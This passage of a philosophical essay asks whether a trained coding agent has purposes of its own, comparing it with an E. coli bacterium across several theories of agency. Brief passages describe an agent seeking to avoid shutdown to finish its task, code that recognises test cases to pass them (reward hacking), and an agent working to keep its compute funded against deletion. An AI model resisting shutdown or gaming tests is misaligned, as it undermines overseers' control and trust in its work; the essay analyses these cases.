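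Di Paolo (2003), in *Organismically-inspired robotics*, discussed simulated robots of this kind. Each had two light sensors, two motors and a small neural network. An evolutionary algorithm had selected networks that made the robots approach lights while keeping the activity of each artificial neuron within set bounds. When a neuron's activity went out of bounds, its connections changed until the activity returned to the permitted range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which made the robots turn away from lights. This pushed neurons out of bounds, their connections changed, and some of the robots eventually approached lights again, although they had not evolved with swapped sensors.

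The robot's self-correction is impressive and entirely internal, but the robot fails for the same reason as the thermostat. A neuron outside its bounds does not cease to exist, and a programmer could widen the bounds without destroying anything. The evolutionary algorithm also created the link between stable neurons and approaching lights, and could have linked stability to avoiding them.

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect damage to its body and learn to keep the body within safe limits. Some of these limits would hold whatever a programmer decided, because a torn skin can stop a robot from working. But the robot would not continually make its own skin, motors or processor, as a cell makes its enzymes. A robot with self-healing skin would come closer to meeting the first condition,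 and one that replaced all its parts from raw materials could meet it.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, acknowledge that engineers have found it hard to build machines that physically produce themselves. They credit Di Paolo's 2003 paper with first proposing an alternative, robots whose patterns of behaviour sustain themselves. Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robot has such patterns, or habits. These habits may count as individuals, but it is unclear whether they are adaptive.

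Xenobots, which researchers build from living cells, show that being an artefact does not make a robot fail the test. Each cell in a xenobot passes. Whether the whole xenobot passes depends on how far it maintains and reorganises itself as a unit. López-Díaz and Gershenson use xenobots to stress-test their theory, without assuming that xenobots are agents.

### What a trained agent consists of

The trained agent that translates billing software is built around a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. *Transforming Agency* uses a sentence beginning "Elephants don't play" to explain how training sets these weights. An untrained model might rate "purple" as the most likely next word. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word, "chess", calculates how a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes.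 It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Later stages of training reward answers that people prefer, or reasoning that another trained model rates highly. For an agent that writes code, the reward can depend on whether the code passes its tests. Training shapes which results the agent pursues and what it treats as an error. The weights then stay the same until someone trains the model again.

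When the agent is not running, its weights, output files and any saved notes remain in storage, and the translation of the software stops. This pause is no more a reason to exclude the agent than dormancy is to exclude a spore. But a spore starts rebuilding itself when it wakes, whereas the agent goes back to translating the software.

During a run, the model adds each new word to the text it reads next, and the results of its tests and file searches go into the same text. The run depends on processors, electricity, cooling and people willing to pay for them. Translating the software correctly does not maintain the processors, and failing a test does not damage them.

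It is not obvious which part of this arrangement the first condition should apply to, a difficulty that *Transforming Agency* also raises. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes a series of layers, in which hardware supports computing infrastructure, the infrastructure supports trained models, and the models support services that institutions run. None of the technical layers seems to qualify:

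- The weights are a static file, and using them does not change them.
- The hardware stays much the same whatever program it runs, and it does not rebuild itself.
- In a run, the text and the computation affect each other, but the machinery that does the computing does not depend on the text.

The company that runs a trained agent is a better candidate for a self-maintaining system than the agent itself. The company pays for the agent's computing out of its earnings, which come partly from the agent's work. If that makes the company self-maintaining, the agent serves the company's purposes as a bee's sting serves the hive.

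### The arguments for excluding trained agents

Xabier Barandiaran, who helped devise the test, applied it to language models with Lola Almendros in *Transforming Agency* (2025). They concluded that the models fail the individuality and normativity conditions completely and the asymmetry condition partly. They call a model reactive because a prompt starts it and it keeps no internal state of its own.

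A language model has been compared to Leonard, the hero of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The comparison helps explain how saved notes can support a long task. It also suggests that memory is the wrong thing to focus on, because Leonard has a living body and regulates what he does, so he would pass all three conditions even if he lost his notes.

In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger lists three differences between organisms and algorithms. The first is self-production. The second is that an organism's symbolic and physical processes are inseparable, while engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware. The third is that organisms live in a "large world" of ambiguous problems and unreliable information, while algorithms exist in a "small world" where everything is already well defined.

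The first difference matters most for the life-based criterion. The second supports it, because an agent that engineers can move to other processors does not continually make the processors it runs on. The third is partly a claim about what algorithms can do. Jaeger claimed in 2023 that they could not deal with ambiguous, ill-defined problems, and later results bear directly on that claim.

Soto and Sonnenschein go further than either paper and claim that only cells are capable of minimal agency. They argue that a hammer can be made of various materials, but an organism's functions are inseparable from its proteins, DNA and membranes. Even if this is true of every organism we know, another material could still support the same kind of organisation, and the life-based criterion doesn't claim otherwise. They also ask who would judge whether an AI system had succeeded, the system or its creator.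 In the billing example, both do. The agent reads the test results and changes its code, but people decided that passing the tests matters.

People supplied the agent's standard, but that does not settle the question either, because Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms, such as social ones, originate outside the individual. They add that the individual internalises such norms and that success or failure has some effect on the individual. A translator who learns her profession's standards from colleagues can lose her confidence or her reputation if she falls short of them. The agent has also internalised a standard, in the sense that training built it into the weights. Failure affects what the agent does next, but it does not change the weights or threaten any organisation that the agent maintains.

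### Rerunning the test on agents of late 2026

Some of the evidence in these papers is now out of date. *Transforming Agency* reported that language models scored far behind humans on tests of agents, that small errors could accumulate disastrously over a long task, and that a model never detected its own mistakes unless prompted. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 that November.

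Freelance projects are often open-ended, so this result counts against Jaeger's claim that algorithms can handle only well-defined problems. It also weakens the charge of reactivity. An agent that works for hours chooses which files to open, runs its own tests and changes its plan when they fail, so one opening instruction explains little of what it does at any given moment. *Transforming Agency* anticipated part of this change, allowing that memory, tools and planning shift the asymmetry towards the model, which can partly overcome its reactivity by rewriting the text that guides it.

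Neither figure bears on individuality. An agent that completed every project would still not be maintaining itself, and a bacterium would score zero.

Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity to explain how an agent might try to avoid being shut down without having acquired a limit of its own. The idea is that if a thing is to reach a certain end, some conditions become necessary for it. The billing agent cannot finish the translation if someone switches it off, so staying on can become a means to finishing. For the bacterium the order is reversed, because finding sugar is a means to staying in existence. But this order cannot be decisive by itself, because the botanists in Leningrad also stayed alive partly to protect their seeds. On the life-based view, they differ from the agent because they were self-maintaining organisms, whatever they were working for.

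A change in how people deploy the agent could affect whether it passes more than any gain in ability. Suppose an agent has to pay for its own computing from an account, and the hosting company deletes it when the balance reaches zero. The agent takes paid work, and takes more when the balance is falling. Its computing, work and payments would each stop without the others. Because Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict the component processes to chemistry, this arrangement comes close to meeting their definition.

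A defender can reply that the company sets the limit at zero and could change it tomorrow, whereas nobody can decide that a bacterium will survive without energy. That reply is good in this case, but it would not work against what Hossaini calls a biodigital agent, a machine that takes energy directly from its environment and reproduces itself. Hossaini thinks such a machine could be dangerous without being very intelligent, and suggests auditing the energy use of digital systems to find one. He says existing AI systems pursue only goals that people assign to them.

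### Anticipation as a further requirement

López-Díaz and Gershenson think even adaptive self-maintenance is not enough for agency. They distinguish four conditions. An autonomous system regenerates the constraints it depends on, and a goal-directed one tends to stay within its viability limits. An agent also produces and revises an internal structure that it uses to adjust its behaviour to possible futures. An open-ended system can change what it is able to sense, do and aim at.

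If agents must prepare for future conditions, fewer simple systems qualify. A simple protocell that pumps out salt only after the salt has leaked in could be autonomous and goal-directed without being an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson also discuss synthetic vesicles that grow and reproduce, but say these are not agents because there is no evidence that they prepare for future conditions. *E. coli* probably still qualifies, since it changes direction when sugar becomes scarcer, without waiting for its energy to run low. Jaeger counts this kind of behaviour as anticipation, arguing that a predictive model can be a simple evolved mechanism and need not involve thought. Flames, storms and thermostats still fail.

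A trained agent does well when judged on anticipation alone. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose measuring anticipation by how much better an observer can predict a system's actions after learning about internal variables that track its possible futures. They also require that disrupting those variables selectively impair the system's adaptive behaviour. An agent's written plan may well meet the first requirement, because an observer who reads it can tell which file the agent will change next. Corrupting the plan would probably disrupt the work too, but whether the work counts as adaptive depends on whether the agent has any viability to protect.

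They therefore combine this measure with others, including a semantic closure index. The index concerns "interpreters", the parts that connect what a system senses to what it does:

index = (total weight of the working interpreters that the system maintains itself) / (total weight of all its interpreters)

Each interpreter's weight reflects how much it matters to the system's viability. A cell should score high because it makes its own receptors. People make most of a trained agent's interpreters, but the agent makes one itself if it writes a script that reads error messages and decides which test to run next. That script can give the agent a low but nonzero score only if the agent has viability limits. Without them, every weight is zero and the index is undefined, so anyone who wants to score a trained agent this way must first decide what would count as its survival.

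## Accounts of purpose that leave life out

A theory can define purpose without saying what would count as a system's survival. The cybernetic account of 1943 relied on error correction alone. Its successors rely on how a system would behave in other circumstances, how well a goal predicts its behaviour, or what shaped the system in the past. Most of them treat the bacterium and the trained agent much more alike than the life-based criterion does.

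### Opportunities and obstacles

Fulda draws on the philosopher Denis Walsh's ecological account, according to which purpose lies in a system's behaviour as a whole, whatever mechanism produces it. On this account, if a system did something in order to reach a goal, then it would have taken a different action if the goal had required one, and if it had had a different goal, it would have done what that goal required.

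Both running cases satisfy the first implication. The bacterium changes direction if the sugar moves, and the agent rewrites its code if someone edits the tests to require invoices in cents rather than dollars. The second implication is easier to test on the agent, which takes on a new goal when someone gives it new instructions. Giving the bacterium a new goal would probably require changing its genes.

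Fulda's *Natural Agency* (2017) defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, which are roughly the opportunities and obstacles that a system's surroundings present, given its goals and abilities. On this view, bacteria are too adaptive to be mere automata, but they cannot respond to rational norms in the open-ended way a cognitive agent can. The definition does not exclude the trained agent, for which a failing test is an obstacle and a program library is an opportunity.

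Fulda excludes machines only by adding a requirement that an agent's goals come from the system itself, and behaviour alone cannot show whether they do. Nahas, who builds on Walsh's account, thinks it risks leaving unclear which systems it applies to, and adds that an agent pursues a way of life, in which many goal-directed activities fit together over the organism's life cycle. The bacterium's feeding, repair and division fit together in this way, whereas the billing agent has one job. This separates the two cases, but partly by relying on the idea of life again. An agent that ran a company's accounts for years and arranged its own upgrades would be harder to classify.

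### Guidance by fields

McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, argues that food-seeking organisms, thermostats and torpedoes share one organisation, in which something moves within a larger structure. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, call this structure a field. A homing torpedo can correct its course wherever it strays because the target ship's sound spreads through the water. A watch that takes the time from a phone corrects itself because the signal reaches it everywhere, whereas a mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it.

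This theory doesn't require a goal-directed system to be alive. It counts a hurricane as goal-directed, and even a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. McShea and Babcock accept this because they think goal-directedness comes in degrees. The degree depends on how many levels are nested inside a system and how many such hierarchies run in parallel. The ball has no relevant levels inside it, while a bacterium has a few. A dung beetle also has systems running in parallel, which steer it by the Milky Way, guide it around obstacles and regulate its growth. For the trained agent, the instructions and tests are together the best candidate for a field, because they can correct the work whichever file the agent has open. The agent would then be goal-directed too, though it is unclear how to count nested levels in a neural network.

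The ball qualifies because McShea and Babcock define plasticity loosely, as the ability to head for the goal from different starting points. Fulda defines it as the ability to change course to deal with a disturbance. A ball can start anywhere on the side of the bowl, but a ridge glued across its path stops it, whereas a bacterium tumbles and swims round an obstacle. Fulda's stricter definition therefore excludes the ball without mentioning life.

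*Living systems are targeted* (2025) objects that field theory models organisms on artefacts and treats every system as a by-product of its relations to fields. The theory does leave little room for intrinsic purpose. In the theory, a guiding field always lies outside the thing it guides, although both may lie inside a larger system. For example, the chemical gradients that guide an embryo's cells are outside each cell but inside the embryo. Whether guidance is internal or external then depends on the level being described, so the distinction no longer separates organisms from machines.

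### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it does. He distinguished three ways to predict a system's behavior: from its physical make-up (the physical stance), from how it is built to work (the design stance), and from the beliefs and desires it ought to have (the intentional stance). Someone playing against a chess program cannot calculate what its circuits will do, but can often predict its next move by assuming it wants to capture the queen.

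Dung uses a pocket calculator in *Understanding Artificial Agency* to show that the test excludes some machines. Saying that the calculator wants to get sums right adds nothing to the prediction that it will display the right answer. By the same standard, attributing goals to the bacterium is only modestly useful. Saying that it wants sugar lets us predict where it will drift, but a biologist who knows how it controls its tumbling can predict this and more, including the behaviour of Adler's galactose mutants. Nobody can predict what the billing agent will do by reading its billions of weights, but anyone who knows its task can predict that it will look into a failed test. The intentional stance therefore supports attributing goals to the agent more strongly than to the bacterium.

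Dennett's view is often thought to make purposes depend on an observer. Jonas's bodiless mathematician, who could follow every molecule in a cell, would not need goals to predict what the cell does. Dung answers that goal-directedness consists in objective patterns of behaviour, which the intentional stance merely helps us to notice. A bacterium, for example, moves towards sugar whichever side it is on, even though the mathematician may not need that pattern to predict its movement.

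Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that each of the conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed depends on an arbitrary choice by the observer. For goals, the difficulty is that every behaviour fits some goal. A rock may have the goal of rolling downhill, and a goal that values all outcomes equally is consistent with whatever a system does. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as Dennett's appeal to usefulness.

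This shows that an observer has to make choices, but not that all choices are equally good. Attributing a goal to the rock lets us predict nothing that we couldn't already predict from gravity, whereas attributing one to the agent lets us predict how it will respond to new problems. A more serious limitation for the present question is that the intentional stance does not distinguish intrinsic from derived purpose, because a goal that predicts the behaviour well counts regardless of who chose it.

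### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares with cheese to its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. MEG measures how much better someone could predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it wants the cheese than by guessing at random.

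Let U(d) be the value of option d if the mouse wants the cheese, which is +1 for moving towards it and −1 for moving away. The model predicts that the mouse will choose d with probability

P(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / (sum of exp(β × U) over all the options)

The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. When β is 0 the model predicts random movement, and when β is very large it predicts that the mouse will always go for the cheese. Among all the behaviours that would obtain the cheese equally often, the formula picks the most random, so that it assumes as little as possible about the mouse apart from its goal. For a single choice between n options,

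MEG = average of [log P(d) − log(1/n)], using the β that makes this largest

The average is over what the mouse actually does. The best β here is log 2, or about 0.69, because the model then predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse. The calculation is:

- goal-based prediction: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50
- random guess: log 0.5 = −0.69
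- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

Scores add up over a series of choices, which raises the bacterium's total. Suppose, very roughly, that it chooses once a second between moving up and down the sugar gradient and moves up 60 per cent of the time. Each choice scores 0.02, so 100 choices score 2.0. The trained agent should score very highly if the goal is to pass the tests, because almost every random series of edits would break the program.

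The result depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any fully deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would tell us little. The result also depends on how easy the goal is to achieve. When they enlarged the target in a simulated grid from one square to four along each of two edges, the score for optimal behaviour towards that target fell, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more ways of behaving lead to it. They therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence for goal-directedness, and warn that a low score may only mean that the observer has not thought of the right goal.

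### Ability, detail and what happens inside

An agent may also score badly because it lacks the ability to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare its performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

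In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two simulated blocks, using measurements with random errors. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and towers built with full use of its measuring ability would average 17 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. On this definition, a bacterium could find very little sugar because its senses were poor and still score close to 1, as long as it made full use of them.

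In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. If a black hole replaces the cheese and every path leads into it, a mouse that seeks the black hole behaves just like one that wanders at random. It is also unclear how specific a goal is, since a mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. The same problem arises in both running cases, since the bacterium may seek sugar or only a change in its receptors, and the agent may seek a correct translation or only to pass tests. An experimenter can often distinguish two such goals by finding a case in which they require different behaviour, as with the galactose mutants, but can never distinguish all of them.

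Looking inside a system may help to identify its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that another program could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This counts against inferring goals from raw weights, but a network's activity while it works may be more informative. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model find its way through simulated mazes and trained separate programs to decode its internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the model's own position and the goal's location, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. Such evidence can distinguish an agent that has no goal from one that has misjudged where the goal is. It can also reveal distractions, such as a useless key that the model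 picked up in 17 per cent of its attempts when a maze had no door.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also distrust behaviour as a guide to agency. They propose that a system, whatever it is made of, can have agency only if its own past activity changes the rules by which it transforms information. A simple thermostat does not meet this condition because its rule never changes. *E. coli* plausibly does, since its receptors adjust their sensitivity after exposure to sugar.

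The trained agent is harder to classify. Its weights stay fixed during a run, so in one sense it applies the same rule throughout. But what it has read and written so far changes how it handles the next test result, so the run as a whole seems to follow a changing rule. Abel and colleagues similarly argue that a fixed rule linking situations to actions looks adaptive if one attends to the changing actions, but not if one attends to the rule itself. Kagan and colleagues object that Abel's view makes agency "a property of perspective", but their own condition has the same problem in this case.

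### Purposes from past selection

Selected-effect theories define function by a system's history. In the best-known version, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, a trait's function is the effect that explains why earlier copies of the trait survived and multiplied. The mechanism that controls *E. coli*'s tumbling has the function of bringing the cell to food, because ancestors with that mechanism found more food and left more descendants. The mechanism has this function even in a dish without sugar, where it achieves nothing. The theory also explains how a salmon can succeed by spawning, even though spawning kills it.

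Justin Garson has extended the theory beyond reproduction. On his version, a trait can also acquire a function if it lasted longer than its rivals in a population because of what it did. For example, connections between nerve cells may compete during development, and the brain keeps only some of them. This raises the possibility that training gives functions to parts of an artificial agent.

Training by gradient descent differs from selection because it can improve a system without comparing it with actual rivals. Suppose a weight w is 3 and its ideal value is 5, so that the error, (w − 5)², is 4. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the error at w, which is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, and moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4, and the error falls to 2.56. A selection procedure could also reach 3.4, but it would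 do so by making three copies of the system with weights of 2.6, 3 and 3.4, measuring their errors and deleting all but the best.

Gradient descent therefore fails Garson's definition on a strict reading, because there is no population. Training by reward comes closer. A coding model may attempt the same problem many times, and the training program then strengthens the tendencies behind the attempts that passed the tests. The attempts are real alternatives, and their results determine which tendencies last, much as in learning by trial and error. It is debatable whether tendencies within one network form a population, but it's hard to see why this should matter much. In both procedures above, the weight has its new value because that value reduces the error. But anyone who drops the requirement of rivals should be ready to find functions in other adjustments too. When someone turns a radio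 dial until the voices are clear, for example, the dial also has its position because of the effect of that position.

Nobody trained the agent on this company's billing software, but Millikan's theory can deal with new cases. Chameleons evolved a mechanism that adjusts their skin colour to their circumstances, so a chameleon's shade can have a function even if no earlier chameleon was that shade. Similarly, if training favoured mechanisms for carrying out instructions, then once the agent is instructed to translate this software, those mechanisms have the function of translating it.

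Selected-effect theories preserve a version of the distinction between intrinsic and derived purpose, but they don't draw it between organisms and machines. A function that results from selection can differ from what the designer intended. Suppose that during training the model sometimes wrote code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. Training would then have rewarded passing the tests, whether or not the code worked. The developers wanted working software, so the agent could have acquired a purpose that nobody meant to give it.

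The main weakness of these theories is that they depend on history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, behaves as Davidson would have, but his heart has no history of selection, so on a selected-effect theory it does not have the function of pumping blood. Millikan accepts this conclusion. Likewise, a bacterium that formed by chance would have no purpose in swimming towards sugar, and an agent would have no purposes if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the right weights for it. On the life-based criterion, the chance bacterium would have purposes from the start. This seems more plausible, at least if the question is what the bacterium is doing now and not how it came to exist.

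### Profiles of agency

Dung rates systems on five dimensions instead of drawing a single dividing line. Goal-directedness in the minimal sense is what one detects by taking the intentional stance. Autonomy is the ability to act without someone else setting the system in motion and, at higher levels, to learn about the world and develop goals that no designer intended. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to the value of intermediate steps. An intentional agent acts for reasons, and Dung considers a system capable of this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them.

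Dung discusses bacteria and the language models of the time. Applied to the two running cases, the definitions give roughly these profiles:

| Dimension | Swimming bacterium | Trained agent translating software |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | High |
| Autonomy | Starts by itself but learns very little | Needs an instruction, then works and learns alone |
| Efficacy | Acts directly on its surroundings | Changes the company's files directly |
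| Planning | None | Extensive |
| Acting for reasons | No | Disputed |

The agent scores higher on most dimensions, though the bacterium does not need anyone to start it. Dung thinks one system can be more of an agent in some respects and less in others, and so deliberately does not say how these scores add up to an answer about whether a system has purposes of its own.

Patrick Butlin's work on reinforcement learning, training in which rewards shape behaviour, suggests a sharper test. As Dung reports, Butlin distinguishes habitual control, which repeats actions that have worked before, from goal-directed control, which represents both the value of outcomes and the actions that lead to them. Psychologists test for the difference by making an outcome worthless. When a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the food then makes it ill, it stops pressing if it is under goal-directed control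 and carries on if it is acting from habit. The galactose mutants behave like the habitual rat, since they keep swimming towards a sugar they cannot use. The billing agent behaves more like the goal-directed rat, because it will normally drop a feature if it learns halfway through that the company no longer wants it.

Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learn to value intermediate steps, because their training favours the greatest total reward rather than the quickest. He also argues that such a system acts for reasons if it uses a model of what its actions would lead to. Dung replies that this shows only goal-directed control, and that acting for reasons is usually thought to require more. Whichever of them is right, the trained agent does better on these tests than the bacterium. A defender of the life-based criterion can accept this ranking of how systems pursue goals and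 still deny that the agent's goals are its own.

### Where the goals came from

Popa defends that denial in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* by appealing to where goals come from. An AI system can choose sub-goals, but on Popa's view they serve a higher-level goal that people set. In Popa's example, software that monitors a user's mental health may overestimate the risk of self-harm when the information is ambiguous, which makes sense only because its designers want people to seek help. An animal's goals of survival and reproduction do not come from anyone's project in this way.

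One reply is that organisms did not choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave *E. coli* its tendency to swim towards sugar, so a goal that comes from outside can still belong to the system that has it. Popa could answer that evolution has no purposes to pass on, whereas developers do. That difference is real, but it does not show that the agent's purposes are merely derived. Breeders and shepherds produce sheepdogs for their own ends, but a good sheepdog will try to herd even when nobody wants it to, so herding is the dog's purpose as well as the shepherd's. A defender of the life-based criterion can say that this is because the dog is alive, but then the argument no longer depends on where the dog's goals came from.

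A more useful test is whether a goal still depends on the person who supplied it. The thermostat aims at 20 degrees only until the householder turns the dial, and the agent works on the billing software only until the company changes its instructions. But training also built into the agent's weights a more general tendency to carry out instructions and persist through obstacles. That tendency would remain if the developers lost interest or went bankrupt, and in this way it resembles the bacterium's inherited tendency to seek sugar. However, a thermostat's wiring also makes it follow the dial after its manufacturer has closed. The comparison with evolution therefore defeats the argument from origins, but it doesn't show that the agent's goals are its own.

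## Does precariousness explain anything

The bacterium and the trained agent both have goals that came from outside them, and both correct their errors as they pursue them. The clearest remaining difference is that only the bacterium is precarious. But some differences between them, such as the bacterium being wet, have no bearing on purpose. Defenders of the life-based criterion think precariousness matters because it explains why living things act purposefully.

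### Fulda's two tests

Fulda proposes two tests for a scientific account of agency, which he calls causal location and explanatory indispensability. Causal location requires the account to specify which physical conditions make something an agent, without using words such as "goal" or "agent". Otherwise, agency looks supernatural. Explanatory indispensability requires the account to show that goals explain something that a full description of those conditions would leave out. If they don't, agency has no explanatory role.

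Fulda thinks the organisational account meets the requirement of causal location, because it identifies agency with a physical arrangement of constraints that maintain one another and regulate their exchanges with the surroundings. He thinks it fails the requirement of indispensability, because it specifies only what a system needs to survive, whereas from an explanation by goals we can also infer what the system would have done in different circumstances. He adds that many goals are not necessary for survival, since an animal that fails to catch an insect does not usually die. Adaptivity weakens this objection, because a missed meal does move the animal a little closer to starvation.

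Walsh's ecological account has the opposite problem. It covers what an organism would have done in other circumstances, but leaves out what happens inside the organism.

Fulda wants to keep both accounts and use them to answer different questions. He compares agency to viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, yet physicists can describe how all three flow without mentioning those molecules. They need the molecules to explain why each fluid is viscous. Similarly, the ecological account would describe what agents do, and the organisational account would explain what makes organisms able to do it.

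This gives precariousness an explanatory role, but the comparison with viscosity is awkward for the life-based criterion. Honey and water are viscous in the same sense despite their different molecules. If agency is like viscosity, a system that was not precarious could also have it if it behaved in the right way.

Precariousness would not have to explain everything about an organism to earn a place in an account of purpose. It might explain any of the following:

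- what a system does from moment to moment
- why the system exists at all
- why some outcomes count as better or worse for it
- how it copes with situations that nothing in its past prepared it for

### Four foragers

A thought experiment can separate being in danger from responding to danger. In it, small machines collect pellets in an arena. Each machine uses one unit of spare material a minute to replace worn parts, and it falls apart when its store runs out. Some can turn a pellet into three units of material, so they depend on the pellets they collect. The others drop their pellets into a bin and get their material from a technician who visits now and then.

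The machines also have one of two controllers. The simple controller always steers towards the nearest pellet. The monitoring controller checks the machine's own store, steers towards the nearest pellet if fewer than five units are left, and otherwise keeps the machine in its shelter. There are four combinations:

| | Depends on the pellets | Supplied by a technician |
|---|---|---|
| Simple controller | Always collects; falls apart if the pellets run out | Always collects; survives without pellets |
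| Monitoring controller | Collects when its store is low; stops when pellets have refilled it | Collects when its store is low; stops when the technician has refilled it |

Let s be what the machine sees and m the amount in its store. Then:

simple controller: next move = C(s)

monitoring controller: next move = C(s, m)

change in m per minute = −1 + 3 × D × (pellets collected per minute) + (units from the technician per minute)

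D is 1 for a machine that depends on its pellets and 0 for one that does not. It appears only in the last line, so it does not directly affect the next move. Suppose two machines have the monitoring controller, but only one depends on pellets. If each has three units left and faces the same pellet, both go and get it, so knowing which one needs the pellet does not help predict what they do. It does help to know which controller a machine has, because with eight units in store a simple machine goes out for the pellet and a monitoring machine stays in.

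An enactive theorist could object that no real organism has a controller separate from its upkeep. *E. coli* turns its flagella, the filaments that propel it, by letting protons flow through its membrane. A starving cell cannot keep up this flow, so it slows down well before it dies. The cell's dependence on upkeep therefore affects its behaviour, but it does so through the present state of the motor. If an experimenter were about to rescue the cell with a drop of broth, it would be in much less danger but would swim no faster until the broth arrived.

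### Dependence over longer periods

Dependence begins to affect behaviour once the pellets have had time to take effect. Suppose the two monitoring machines each start with three units and collect one pellet in the first minute. The machine that depends on pellets now has 3 − 1 + 3 = 5 units and returns to its shelter. The other has two units and carries on collecting. To explain this difference in behaviour, an engineer would have to mention that only one of the machines gains units from the pellets.

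Over a longer period, dependence also affects which machines are left. Suppose an engineer wires the controllers of 100 machines at random, so that ten machines approach pellets and ninety ignore them, and gives each machine ten units. If they all depend on pellets, the ninety fall apart after ten minutes, leaving only the ten that approach pellets. If a technician supplies every machine instead, all 100 remain, and most of them ignore pellets. Precariousness can therefore explain why the systems we come across tend to seek what they need, but not how any of them finds it.

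Training can produce a similar result without anything falling apart, because the training program weakens tendencies that lead to failure. But somebody has to choose what counts as failure in training, whereas machines that depend on pellets and ignore them disappear without anyone choosing a standard. This supports the claim that an organism's norms need no author. The explanation is historical, however, since the ten machines are there because of what they did earlier. If the machines could reproduce, this would become an explanation by natural selection, which selected-effect theories of purpose already use.

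### What attracts *E. coli*

The real bacterium depends on its food, but we need an experiment to find out whether it monitors its own condition. In *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), Adler filled a thin glass tube with a solution of a chemical, dipped the end into a liquid full of swimming *E. coli*, and waited about an hour. He then spread the contents on a plate of nutrient jelly and counted the colonies that grew, which showed how many bacteria had swum in. A tube without the chemical showed how many would have entered by chance.

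Adler concluded that the cells detect the chemicals themselves, through at least five kinds of receptor, and not the benefit they get from them. Mutants that could not use galactose still swam towards it, and normal cells gathered in tubes of D-fucose, a close chemical relative of galactose that they cannot use. Cells following the energy they got from a chemical should not have done either. Glycerol, which normal cells can use, did not attract them, and some mutants fed on galactose normally but did not swim towards it. Cells also kept swimming towards an attractant when the liquid around them already contained plenty of other food.

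In this behaviour *E. coli* resembles the machine that depends on pellets but has the simple controller. Sugar keeps the cell alive, but the cell responds to the sugar and not to its own condition. Evolution linked this response to survival by favouring receptors for chemicals that were usually worth finding. If adaptivity strictly requires a system to detect its own drift towards breakdown, swimming up a galactose gradient is not an example of it.

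Adler's results also count against one of Fulda's reasons for thinking that goals are indispensable. Fulda argues that if the pathway that brings a bacterium to glucose had failed, the bacterium would have used another response from its repertoire, and that a description of the mechanism leaves this out. The mutants without a working galactose receptor could have fed on the galactose in Adler's tubes, but no other response took them to it.

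But *E. coli* also has a second way of steering. Zhulin and colleagues (1997), in *Glycerol elicits energy taxis of Escherichia coli and Salmonella typhimurium*, found that low concentrations of glycerol attract it. The attraction depended on the cells' ability to metabolise the glycerol, and it coincided with a rise in the voltage across their membranes, which cells use as a source of energy. When lactate was already supplying the cells with energy, adding glycerol no longer raised the voltage or attracted them. Unlike the cells that swam towards galactose, these cells were responding to a change in their own condition, as the monitoring machines do.

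So the claim that bacteria respond to their own viability is true of some of their behaviour but false of some of the most famous examples. Even the response to glycerol depends on membrane voltage, which is only a sign of viability, so a chemical that raised the voltage while damaging the cell's DNA would presumably attract the cell too.

### A model cell guided by its metabolism

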